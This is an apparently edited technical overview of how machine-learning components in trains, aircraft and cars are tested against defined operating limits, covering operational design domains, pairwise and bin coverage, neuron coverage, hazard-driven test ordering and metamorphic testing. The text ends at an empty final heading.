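# Testing machine-learning components against defined operating limits

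## What is tested, and why ordinary software testing falls short

In machine learning, developers fit a program's behaviour to data or experience instead of writing out rules. A learning component is a part made this way within a larger system. Cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices now contain learning components, often because nobody can write the rules. For example, no engineer could list every arrangement of pixels that shows a fallen tree. Before release, developers have to show that the component behaves acceptably within its operating limits, which are the stated conditions in which people may use it and the bounds its outputs must respect in those conditions. Mathematical proof covers only a small part of that job so far, so most of the evidence comes from tests.

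### A camera that looks for obstacles

On a driverless train, a machine-learning component might take each image from a front-facing camera and report whether there is an obstacle on the track. A human driver does this job on most trains today. The German research project safe.trAIn worked on how to argue that a learning component could do it safely on a regional train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes which parts of that argument the project was able to support.

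The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that a different German project, AutomatedTrain, has sent a driverless train from its depot to its starting station, detecting and reacting to obstacles on the way. But Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) explains that, because of current standards, the project planned no safety-relevant function that relies on machine learning. Its system reacts in the same way to anything on the track, without classifying objects.

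The component in the example is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. People label thousands of camera images, and training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels closely. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description. The training examples are pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, where x is an image and y is its label, and y = f(x) for some unknown function f. Training reduces a "loss", a measure of how far a function h is from the right answers, so that h approximates f. A single high-definition frame contains more than six million values, so engineers usually shrink or crop the images first.

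An obstacle matters only if it is on the train's own track, so the system must also detect where the track is. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), also from safe.trAIn, uses the example of a separate machine-learning component that labels each pixel of the image as track or not track.

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters and the validation set to compare versions during development, such as a larger network against a smaller one. They keep the test set out of training altogether and use it to estimate how the finished component will perform on new images. The separation matters because a network can fit its training images very closely and still do badly on others. Validation scores also become less reliable with repeated use, because a team that tries two hundred versions and keeps the best scorer has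 partly picked the version that happens to suit those images.

In AutomatedTrain, the detection system passes its result to a central control unit, which calculates the braking distance, sounds the horn and, depending on how close the object is, applies the service brake or the emergency brake. Engineers can specify and test this braking logic with conventional methods, as Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) point out for their driverless freight train design in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. The main difficulty is testing the part that classifies images as "obstacle" or "no obstacle".

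### Limits, failures and two kinds of checking

Operating limits on inputs describe the conditions the component must handle. AutomatedTrain's limits are narrow, covering only runs without passengers or level crossings, at up to 40 km/h. Input limits also cover weather, light and dirt on the lens. The full written description of these conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD), and writing a good one takes considerable work.

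Limits on outputs set how wrong the component may be. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. Its detector must find a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. It must report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A train detector needs similar bounds at different distances.

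A critical failure is a wrong output that can lead to serious harm in the system around the component. For the train, Gleirscher and colleagues define it as the detector signalling "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. They take 10⁻⁷ per hour as the highest tolerable rate for a freight train, or one such failure in more than a thousand years of continuous running. They justify this rate on the grounds that a freight train puts fewer people at risk than a passenger train. The same kind of error can be more dangerous in one system than in another. A false alarm on the railway mostly causes delays, but a car that brakes for a stop sign that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision.

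Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its safety purpose. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines the terms this way. Machine-learning developers use a "validation set" to choose between networks, but this is not validation in the safety engineer's sense.

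Test results are useful only if the component in service is the same one the testers examined. A frozen component meets this condition because its parameters don't change after release. An adaptive component keeps changing its parameters or stored experience in use, so old test results gradually stop applying to it. The obstacle detector in the example is frozen.

### Where ordinary software testing stops working

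In conventional safety-critical software, a reviewer can trace a written requirement through the design to the code, and back again. A learning component cannot be traced this way. The National Academies committee observed that the specification of such a component is effectively its set of training examples. The code that runs the network may be correct even when the network has learned the wrong pattern from the data. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, an error that reviewing the code would not have revealed. For the same reason, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded that engineers cannot validate obstacle detection under the existing European rail software standards, which do not cover functions whose safety depends on the choice of data.

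A specification made of examples is also always incomplete, because nobody can collect an image of every possible situation. Engineers have to assume that an input "between" two training examples will produce an output between their labels. The committee warns that some learning algorithms have difficulty with this.

When a tester finds a fault in ordinary software, a programmer corrects the faulty lines and runs the test again. Wiesbrock (2026) writes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that this classical bug fixing is impossible when the detector misses an obstacle. No line of code instructs the detector to ignore fallen branches, for example. Developers can add pictures of branches and train the network again, but this may change parameters throughout the network and cause errors on images it previously handled correctly. Training also involves chance, so each run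 produces a somewhat different network. Gleirscher and colleagues account for this in their test procedure. If the network fails to recognise too many sample obstacles, the team extends the training data, retrains the network, works out again which groups of images it treats alike, and repeats the verification runs.

Some errors will remain however long the team keeps working. A distant object in fog may not be identifiable from the image. Training data have gaps and wrong labels, and learning methods tend to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. To show how far there is to go, the National Academies committee compared the best image classifier it cited, which gets 97.0% of a standard benchmark right, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because naming the object in a photograph is a different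 task from checking a railway track, and the committee gives no unit for its one in a billion, whereas railway engineers count failures per hour. Still, the two error rates differ by a factor of thirty million, so even a rough comparison shows a large gap.

A single test result, pass or fail, is not enough to judge whether a component is fit for use. Wiesbrock concludes that testers can interpret the results only statistically. The test images therefore need to cover all the conditions found in service and reflect how often each occurs.

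The rest of the system has to compensate for the errors that remain. Gleirscher and colleagues pair a channel that uses a neural network with one that uses conventional image processing, and a voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. They calculate that three such pairs would have a critical failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras as the only sensors. The calculation depends on the channels failing independently. If each of two channels misses one obstacle in a thousand and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle about once in a million. But if fog makes both channels miss the same obstacles, the rate stays close to one in a thousand, and the second channel helps very little. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore require a statistical test of independence.

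### From hazard analysis to release

A team therefore needs a process that connects harm on the track to numbers it can measure on a network. One widely used process is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York. Its six stages run alongside development and produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a stop-sign detector.

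Engineers start with a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, listing what could go wrong and how bad it would be. In the scoping stage, they work out the component's share of the risk. They decide how many missed stop signs per thousand miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimate how many signs the car will encounter in that distance and how many frames each will appear in. They derive the 95% requirement from these figures, and the 80 metres from the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road.

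Next, the team turns these requirements into quantities that suit machine learning. The example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit the real signs. The score must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. This looks like the most delicate step, because a good average can include serious failures. A detector on a train, for example, could score 0.90 and miss every person lying down. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the threshold, but they list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

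In the data stage, which comes next, the team checks that the data are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes and complete with respect to the listed conditions. In the example, the images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that do not occur on British roads. Few images showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. Completeness takes a lot of work because the six listed conditions, with three or four levels each, give 1,728 combinations, including some that are impossible.

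Training then yields many candidate networks. The developers check them on internal test data and choose one, weighing missed signs against false detections and recording their reasons. Testers run the chosen network on the verification data only after the developers consider it fit for release. This data must be collected and managed independently of development, and it deliberately over-represents difficult but realistic scenes, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Testers also thicken the fog step by step until the score drops below 0.90, then compare that fog level with the level they expect in normal operation.

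Deployment, the final stage, can make the detector worse, because the small computer in the car may need a lighter software library that stores the parameters less precisely. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the real hardware. A failure at any stage may send the team back to the data or the requirements.

The stop-sign case is an illustration, not a record of a released product. The safe.trAIn team's work on the train was more sobering. The team combined AMLAS with the railway's own development process and listed 22 AI-specific concerns that the safety case had to address. Zeller and Schnitzer report that suitable methods exist for many of them. But the project could not show that its detector would be reliable in corner cases, the rare and awkward situations at the edges of the ODD, or that synthetic images were close enough to real ones. It did not address how to measure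 the network's uncertainty, and it had not yet applied the available methods for detecting changes in operating conditions.

The team also had no finished railway standard to follow. In 2023, when the project published an earlier paper, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, no safety standard described how to develop safety-critical machine learning. Two years later, Zeller and Schnitzer could point to an annex in a railway software standard that describes the difficulties in general terms, and to a new specification for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, that explains how to build the safety argument but does not set the requirements the AI has to meet.

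### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies committee, which described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, found similar gaps well beyond the railway. Its main complaint is that researchers mostly evaluate the model alone, usually only for accuracy, and have done far less to evaluate the complete system where people will use it. The committee found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on evaluation after a component is integrated into a larger system, or while that system is operating. For the train, scoring a detector on a folder of images does not establish whether the train will stop in time.

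The committee also distinguishes three qualities that test reports often conflate. Reliability is good performance under expected conditions. Robustness is acceptable performance when conditions are adverse or somewhat different from the training data. Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover, when something unexpected happens. Researchers have concentrated on the reliability of models and have recently focused more on robustness, but they have done little work on resilience.

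The committee considered general performance scores insufficient for judging safety and called for measures tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios. A team would then set a stricter error limit for a person on the track at dusk than for a plastic bag at noon, and check each separately. Methods for proving properties of neural networks could not replace these tests because researchers had tried them only on small networks and small images, orders of magnitude smaller than the perception models then in use.

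More testing of the present kind would not close every gap. Test tracks cannot reproduce enough combinations of weather, light and traffic, so the committee wants testers to use faithful digital copies of the system and its surroundings as well. It also noted that nobody can check before release whether the unfamiliar things used in testing are a fair sample of those that will turn up on the line. For example, testers can hold back all pictures of cattle during training and see whether the system flags a cow as unfamiliar, but it might still fail to flag other things it has never seen.

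## Describing the operating limits and measuring how much of them is tested

To measure how much of an operational design domain (ODD) a set of tests covers, developers need to define the ODD with measurable parameters, such as visibility in metres, rather than terms such as "normal weather". They also need a range for each parameter and a record of how the parameters depend on each other. These choices determine what any later coverage figure means.

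### The system's conditions and the component's

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates two descriptions that other industries often merge. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which a whole AI-based system should work, and the operational design domain (ODD) is the set for one learning component inside that system. Carmakers usually apply the term ODD to the whole automated driving system, so readers have to check which meaning a document uses.

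EASA added the ODD because the OD is too coarse for training a network. The OD of a driverless train might list rain, fog, hours of service and top speed. The developers of its camera component also have to specify properties such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, which EASA gives as examples of parameters that may appear only in the ODD. Where an ODD parameter has a counterpart in the OD, developers must record the link.

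The detector's ODD range can differ from the range of conditions in which the trains run. Suppose the trains run in fog with visibility down to 50 metres, but the detector meets its requirements only down to 120 metres. EASA allows the developers to end the ODD at 120 metres, but another measure, such as a radar or a speed restriction, then has to deal with the thicker fog. Reviewers should look closely at this narrowing because it improves the detector's test results without making the train safer. Occasionally the ODD range is wider than the trains' operating range, because training on more extreme conditions can improve performance within the operating limits.

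The guidance is still provisional. EASA (2026) says it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a draft of the next issue of its guidance in June 2026.

### Building an ODD

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but leaves the tools and processes to developers. Its proposed process starts from a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how. Developers work out the OD and the system's functions from this concept, then derive the component's ODD.

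The obstacle detector on the driverless train is an example, with invented figures. The team first chooses parameters by asking what could make the detector miss something on the track. The team then divides each parameter into a few values that testers can reproduce and notes the reason for each limit.

| Parameter | Values | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | standing person, lying person, car, fallen tree, large animal | collisions in the hazard analysis |
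| Distance | 0–30, 30–60, 60–90, 90–120 m | stopping distance at 40 km/h |
| Light | daylight, low sun, dusk, night | hours of service |
| Precipitation | none, rain, heavy snow | weather in which the line stays open |
| Visibility | over 1 km, 300 m–1 km, 120–300 m | obstacle must be visible at the stopping distance |
| Lens | clean, dirty | cleaning schedule |

The train's stopping distance determines the longest distance at which the detector must work. At 40 km/h the train covers 11.1 metres per second. If the system takes two seconds to react and the brakes then slow the train at 0.7 m/s², it needs 11.1 × 2 + 11.1² / (2 × 0.7) metres to stop, or about 110 metres. A detector that works at distances up to 120 metres leaves a margin of about 10 metres. If the operator later wanted to run at 60 km/h, the stopping distance would rise to 232 metres, and the team would have to extend the distance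 and visibility ranges and collect new test images. If the reason for the limit isn't written beside it, somebody could easily raise the speed without updating the detector's ODD.

EASA also expects developers to record when one parameter's permitted range depends on another's value. On this line, snow on the rails might reduce braking to 0.5 m/s². The train would then need about 146 metres to stop from 40 km/h, which is further than the detector can see. The team therefore has to set a lower top speed for heavy snow, and 36 km/h brings the stopping distance back to 120 metres.

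The team can also remove combinations that cannot occur. Heavy snowfall by itself cuts visibility to well below a kilometre, so no test needs heavy snow with visibility over 1 km. Combinations that merely seem unlikely should stay in, because it is easy to mistake a possible combination for an impossible one. For example, low sun can shine into the lens during fog, because shallow ground fog forms around sunrise.

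EASA wants specialists in both the component and the surrounding system to review the parameters, ranges and dependencies. It defines two kinds of awkward data that they should look for. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one parameter, so software can spot it easily. A novelty lies inside every range, but only because the team left out a parameter that would have excluded it. For example, if a railway team had considered dirt on the camera lens but not ice, a check against the written ODD would not flag an image taken through an icy lens.

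### Covering pairs and triples

The six parameters in the table have 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 values, which gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 combinations. Excluding heavy snow with visibility over 1 km leaves 1,280. These are manageable in a simulator, but staging them on a real track would take far too long. Adding four more parameters with four values each would multiply the number of combinations by 256.

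Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering small combinations of values instead of every full combination. Pairwise coverage requires each value of a parameter to appear with each value of every other parameter in at least one test. The full table contains 181 such pairs, and a single test covers 15 of them. One image of a lying person at 90–120 metres, at dusk, in rain, with visibility over 1 km and a dirty lens covers "lying person and dusk", "dusk and dirty lens" and 13 more.

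Pairwise coverage needs at least 20 tests, because obstacle and distance, the two parameters with the most values, form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs and each test can contain only one of them. For triples, the three parameters with the most values give a minimum of 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 tests. Both minimums are far below the full table of 1,440, and leaving out the impossible snow pair does not change them. Under similar guidance from EASA, developers should have evaluated the component's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" before they declare verification complete.

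Complete pairwise coverage guarantees that at least one test will reveal a miss if some pair of values always causes one, but it does not guarantee this for combinations of three values. Suppose the detector fails only for a lying person at 90–120 metres at dusk. A suite of 20 tests can include at most 20 of the 80 combinations of obstacle, distance and light, so at least 60 go untested, and this may be one of them. Testers of conventional software accept that risk because many of its faults are caused by a combination of just two settings. We have less reason to expect this of a neural network, because its output depends on all the pixels at once.

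A second weakness is that each pair of values covers many different images. "Lying person at dusk" includes dark and light clothing, different postures, and every kind of background. One correct detection proves little about the rest, because a detector that misses one such person in ten would still pass a single-image test 90% of the time. Testers therefore need many images and a separate error rate for each pair.

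### From 55 million combinations to 76,416

Some researchers want every combination covered, including the unlikely ones. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set out a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. It has five steps:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no dangerous differences.
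2. Work out which dependencies follow exactly from physics and which the team can only estimate from data.
3. Use the dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and keep any doubtful ones.
4. Divide each remaining range into intervals, or bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test, and list those that contain none.

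Coverage is the share of the remaining combinations that have at least one test in them. It has to reach 100%. Until it does, testers turn the empty combinations into new scenarios, run them and count again.

The team tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD has five variables: the altitude difference between the two aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins), and the system's previous advice (9 bins). Together, these give 55,296,000 combinations.

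Most of the reduction came from giving two variables a single bin each. The other aircraft's vertical speed needed only one because that aircraft always flew level in the available simulations. The previous advice got one because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. That left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

The team then counted an altitude difference of 100 feet or less at the closest point as a conflict. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, so a conflict is possible only if the current altitude difference is at most 100 feet plus 3,200 feet for each minute remaining, or about 633 feet with ten seconds left. The team removed states above this limit, and also those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer.

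The 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. The reduction removed more than two thirds of those 6,455 as irrelevant, leaving coverage at 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. These figures show that a large data set can be concentrated in a very small part of the ODD, though nobody had designed the simulations for coverage.

Stefani and colleagues say the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. The altitude rule supports this claim well because it assumes the worst possible climb or descent. The other reductions are harder to accept. Complete coverage of the 76,416 combinations would provide no evidence about an aircraft that climbs or descends towards the one carrying the system. Bad advice could also create a conflict between two aircraft that are moving apart, for example if the lower one is descending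 and the network wrongly tells its pilot to climb. A team looking for harmful advice would probably want to keep those states in.

Coverage looks much higher when each variable is checked separately. A companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), measured data from the same series of simulations, with slightly different ranges and bins. The data reached all the bins for time to closest approach, 89.65% of those for altitude difference and 64.35% of those for the aircraft's own vertical speed. The other analysis found that the data covered about 3% of the combinations, but someone who saw only the single-variable figures might think the testing was nearly complete. A count of filled bins also cannot show that the altitude data were bunched within about 500 feet of the other aircraft,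 very unlike the spread the team had assumed for real encounters.

Even 100% coverage would show only that every bin had been tested, because a bin counts as covered whether the component passed or failed there. Stefani and colleagues make this point and call coverage necessary but not sufficient. They compare it to running a faulty line of code, which exposes the fault only if the error also disturbs the program's state and reaches the output. Their case study is also small, ending with three variables. They did not need the first step, merging parameters, and they used equal bins throughout, so the parts of the method meant for large ODDs are still untested.

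### Deriving the limits from recorded data

All of this assumes that experts can write the ODD. They can usually give a range for altitude or speed, but it is much harder to describe how a dozen parameters vary together in real traffic or weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the ODD from data recorded during operation.

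Each recorded state becomes an "anchor point" in a space with one dimension per parameter. Around each anchor the method places a smooth bump, highest at the anchor and falling towards zero with distance. The height of anchor i's bump at a new state x is αᵢ(x), between 0 and 1. The method combines the bumps as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others nothing, α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the team holds back some recorded data and decides what share of normal states it is willing to exclude by mistake, for example 10%. The typical spacing between anchors determines the width of the bumps, and isolated anchors get narrower ones. If the team also has examples of states that must lie outside the ODD, an algorithm shrinks the most influential bumps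 until those examples all fall below a stricter limit.

A simpler alternative is the convex hull, the shape a tight elastic skin would form around all the data points. It also encloses any hole in the data. To compare the two, the team cut a region out of the vertical collision-avoidance data and tested points from it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of them. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given examples from the region as forbidden states.

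The main test used 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. The team knew the true ODD of both systems, so it could check the results on a million sample states for each. More than 99% of the states that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the threshold set for 10% mistaken exclusions, it included only 59.2% of the true ODD states in the vertical system and 46.1% in the horizontal one. The recorded flights never entered large parts of the true ODD, and the method cannot identify those parts as permitted.

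Missing permitted conditions is usually the safer error, since the likely result is an unnecessary warning. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that the method finds where data are dense, and common conditions are not necessarily safe. If train drivers regularly passed a certain signal too fast, the method would include that habit in the ODD. The team also did not test what happens when some records are mislabeled or when conditions change after the recording. The result is most useful as a check on an expert's ODD, since a disagreement between the two means that either the expert overlooked something or the recordings are incomplete.

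### Human descriptions and what the network responds to

Researchers at the University of York have raised a more basic objection. People describe operating limits in terms they understand, such as fog, dusk or heavy rain, but these may not be the distinctions that matter to a neural network, which receives only pixel values. For example, an ODD for the network that took snow in the background as evidence of a bear could have listed the animal, its distance, the light and the weather. Testers could have covered every combination without asking whether dogs also appeared in front of snow that had fallen the day before.

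This problem mostly does not arise in the collision-avoidance studies, because their networks receive the ODD parameters directly as inputs: the altitude difference, vertical speeds and time. A camera network receives millions of values, which a parameter such as "dusk" summarizes only loosely. Good results on VerticalCAS are therefore weak evidence that ODD coverage will work as well for images. Stefani and colleagues note a related limit of their method: counting bins would not reveal that a network may internally treat two very different inputs as nearly the same, or two similar inputs as very different.

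Data can define the limits instead of a list of words, as the method of Christensen and colleagues partly does. The method can find boundaries that no expert would have drawn, but people still choose which parameters it uses. If nobody records whether there is snow on the ground, no analysis of the recorded parameters will reveal that snow matters.

EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background in an image. Its guidance describes a function that examines the images themselves and estimates how likely a set of them is to come from the intended conditions. The estimate should be high for suitable images and low for others, and developers can check this without labelling any obstacles. However, for images, such a function would often be a trained network too. Christensen and colleagues decided against learned detectors in their own method because a learned detector would need its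 own safety argument and even its own ODD. The York objection therefore still seems to apply to cameras. A sensible team would use the written ODD to plan its tests, then look for patterns in the failures that the ODD does not explain, and add parameters to cover them.

### Coverage inside the network

Researchers have also tried to avoid relying on human descriptions by measuring how much of the network itself the tests exercise. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Code coverage itself is almost useless for a neural network because nearly every image runs the same code, with only the numbers changing.

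In 2017 a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron is a small unit in the network that combines several numbers into one output. It counts as covered if its output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons covered. In a network of ten neurons, if one image activates four and another activates two of those and two new ones, coverage is 60%. A tester can then look for images that activate the remaining four.

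This measure is easy to compute and needs no labels, but lowering the threshold raises coverage without adding any tests. Activating a neuron also does not show that it plays the right role. In the bear example, a picture of a bear in snow would cover a neuron that responds to snow, and the network would classify the picture correctly for the wrong reason.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more failures. They added the goal of raising neuron coverage to existing methods for generating misleading inputs, then compared the resulting tests. Tests with higher coverage tended to detect fewer defects. Their inputs also looked less natural, and the network's wrong answers were concentrated on fewer classes. This is evidence against using neuron coverage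 as a target when generating tests. It does not rule out every use of the measure, but it removes the main reason for trusting a high score, which is the expectation that tests with higher coverage find more failures.

Other researchers responded with more detailed criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists many that appeared between 2017 and 2024. Some divide each neuron's normal range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others track paths through the network, or count only the neurons that matter most for a decision. A 2023 criterion called NLC is computed over whole layers and accounts for how their neurons' outputs vary together, so it doesn't need the arbitrary threshold.

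*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) challenges NLC as well, reporting flaws in the design of the experiments that supported it. It also points out that researchers across the field have no definitive ground truth against which to compare coverage criteria. In conventional software, they can plant known bugs and see which test suites find them. What should count as a bug in a neural network is less clear, so two studies can rank the same criteria differently and both look reasonable.

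Some coverage criteria also require too much computation for large networks. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the criteria by how much computation they need before choosing which to try on language models. For one early criterion, the number of steps grows with the number of pairs of tests multiplied by the square of the number of neurons. A thousand tests on a network with a million neurons would take on the order of 10¹⁸ steps, and the study left that criterion out.

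No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. Research on new criteria continues, but safety engineers now focus more on a component's operating conditions than on its internals. Stefani and colleagues describe this shift in aviation, where "coverage" used to mean coverage of the code and now increasingly means coverage of the ODD. They would still like to measure the network's internal representation as well, because ODD coverage alone does not answer the York objection.

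Another suggestion is to borrow mutation analysis from conventional software testing. Testers damage the component in small ways, such as altering some of its parameters, and check whether any tests fail. If a damaged obstacle detector misses more people at dusk but still passes every test, the suite doesn't test dusk conditions well enough, even if it covers every bin of operating conditions.

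## Searching for critical failures

The obstacle detector's ODD has 1,280 combinations of conditions, and each one needs many images. A team that works through them in spreadsheet order might find out in the last week that the detector misses people lying on the track. It would then have to collect new images, retrain the network and repeat most of the tests. Testers therefore try to find dangerous failures early. They usually order tests by risk, which combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) takes this approach to AI systems in general. Testers identify the risks and then choose test methods to suit them.

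### From hazards to a list of tests

Carmakers rank hazards using hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies it to SimLingo, a neural-network driving system that turns images and language into driving actions. The analysts listed the system's functions and the ways each could go wrong. They then considered each malfunction in an operating situation and rated how severe the result would be, how likely it was and how well someone could still control it. They set a safety goal for each top-priority hazard. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) combines HARA with a matching analysis of deliberate attacks, since either fog or tampering with the scene can make a network miss an obstacle.

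From each hazard, testers work back to the component errors that could cause it, and then look for the cheapest test that could reveal each error. For the train, the list might start like this, with the worst harm at the top:

| Harm | Component error behind it | Cheap test to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Train hits a person | Detector misses someone lying down or half hidden | Run existing labelled pictures of people, sorted by posture |
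| Train hits a fallen tree | Detector ignores an object unlike its training data | Paste cut-out trees into pictures of the track |
| Train brakes too late | Detector loses the obstacle in some frames | Replay recorded video and count the gaps |
| Trains run late | Detector reports shadows as obstacles | Replay a day of recordings of empty track |

These tests take minutes or hours on a computer, while laying a dummy on the rails at dusk means closing the line for a night. If the detector fails on the pictures, the team can postpone the track test, because it has to retrain the network anyway. The team still needs to run the track test if the detector passes.

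*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) starts from classes of defect, such as sensitivity to noise or gaps in the listed conditions, and adds test images aimed at each class. Its stop-sign recogniser missed 3.33% of signs on a standard set of German traffic signs, but 32.6% when artificial snow was added to the images. A second component marked which pixels belonged to railway track. Its test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Adding artificial fog cut the overlap score between predicted and true track areas from about 58% to 44%.

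The drop in the railway score supports the earlier warning that high coverage means little if the ODD leaves out a condition. The exact figures are less reliable because Sahu and Carlan altered existing pictures and left open whether synthetic test data can replace real data. In another experiment, they generated images to trigger combinations of neurons that the test set had missed, and the recogniser failed on 98.33% of these images. Such images may not resemble anything a car would encounter, so a failure on an artificial image is best treated as a reason to collect real ones.

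*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025) reports that teams building products with machine learning rarely adopt established methods of hazard analysis, which require a lot of time and experienced specialists. It proposes that language models draft part of the analysis and that people check the critical steps. The main reason to also search automatically is that even a careful analysis covers only the errors somebody thought of.

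### Deciding that an output is wrong

A computer can run a million tests overnight, but testers also need a way to identify which outputs are wrong, called an oracle. The most direct oracle is a label, such as a box that a person draws around the obstacle in each image. The test compares the detector's box with this one. Labels are expensive, and some are wrong. They also exist only for images that somebody has already examined, so a search that generates new images has no labels for them. A simulator avoids this problem because it already has the position of every object it has drawn.

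A few simple checks can be very useful for finding failures in a complete vehicle. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the part of the Baidu Apollo driving system that plans the car's movements. They counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car collided with something, got stuck or did not complete its trip. These checks do not require agreement on the ideal manoeuvre, which helps because more than one may be reasonable. For example, a car behind a stationary vehicle could wait or go around it. However, the checks miss drives that end well only by luck.

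Testers without labels can use differential testing, in which they run the same input through two systems and examine every disagreement. This works well for finding changes between versions, but a disagreement does not show which system is wrong or whether the difference matters for safety. The method also misses mistakes that both systems make, which may happen when two networks are trained on the same images.

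Metamorphic testing checks how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, explain it with a program that computes sin(x). A tester who doesn't know the correct value of sin(x) can still run the program on x and on x + 2π. The two results must be equal, so any difference reveals a fault. The general form is a rule with two parts:

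if R_in(x₁, x₂) holds, then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must hold.

Here R_in describes how the inputs are related, R_out describes how the outputs should be related, and f is the component under test. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists rules of this kind for vehicle perception. For example, a change in brightness should not significantly change the detected objects, the detector should still find a partly covered object, and an artificial object added to the scene should appear in the results.

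The rules need tolerances. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) found that requiring exactly equal detections causes many false alarms, because the detected positions drift slightly. The rules also need limits on how much a picture is changed, since enough darkening will make the person invisible. For the train, a reasonable rule might be that darkening a daylight picture by 10% must not remove a person from the results or move the box by more than 20 centimetres.

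In the largest trial so far, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules from earlier research and applied 36 of them to GPT-4 and two other language models. One rule required a model to give the same answer when a passage was paraphrased. In 561,267 tests, the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. The team checked 937 of the violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults. Testing against labels found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests exposed some that the labels had missed, a share the team puts at 11%.

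A violation therefore indicates a possible failure for someone to check. A pass is even weaker evidence, because these rules test whether outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct. For example, a detector that misses the same person in both the bright and dark pictures still satisfies the brightness rule.

### Scoring near misses

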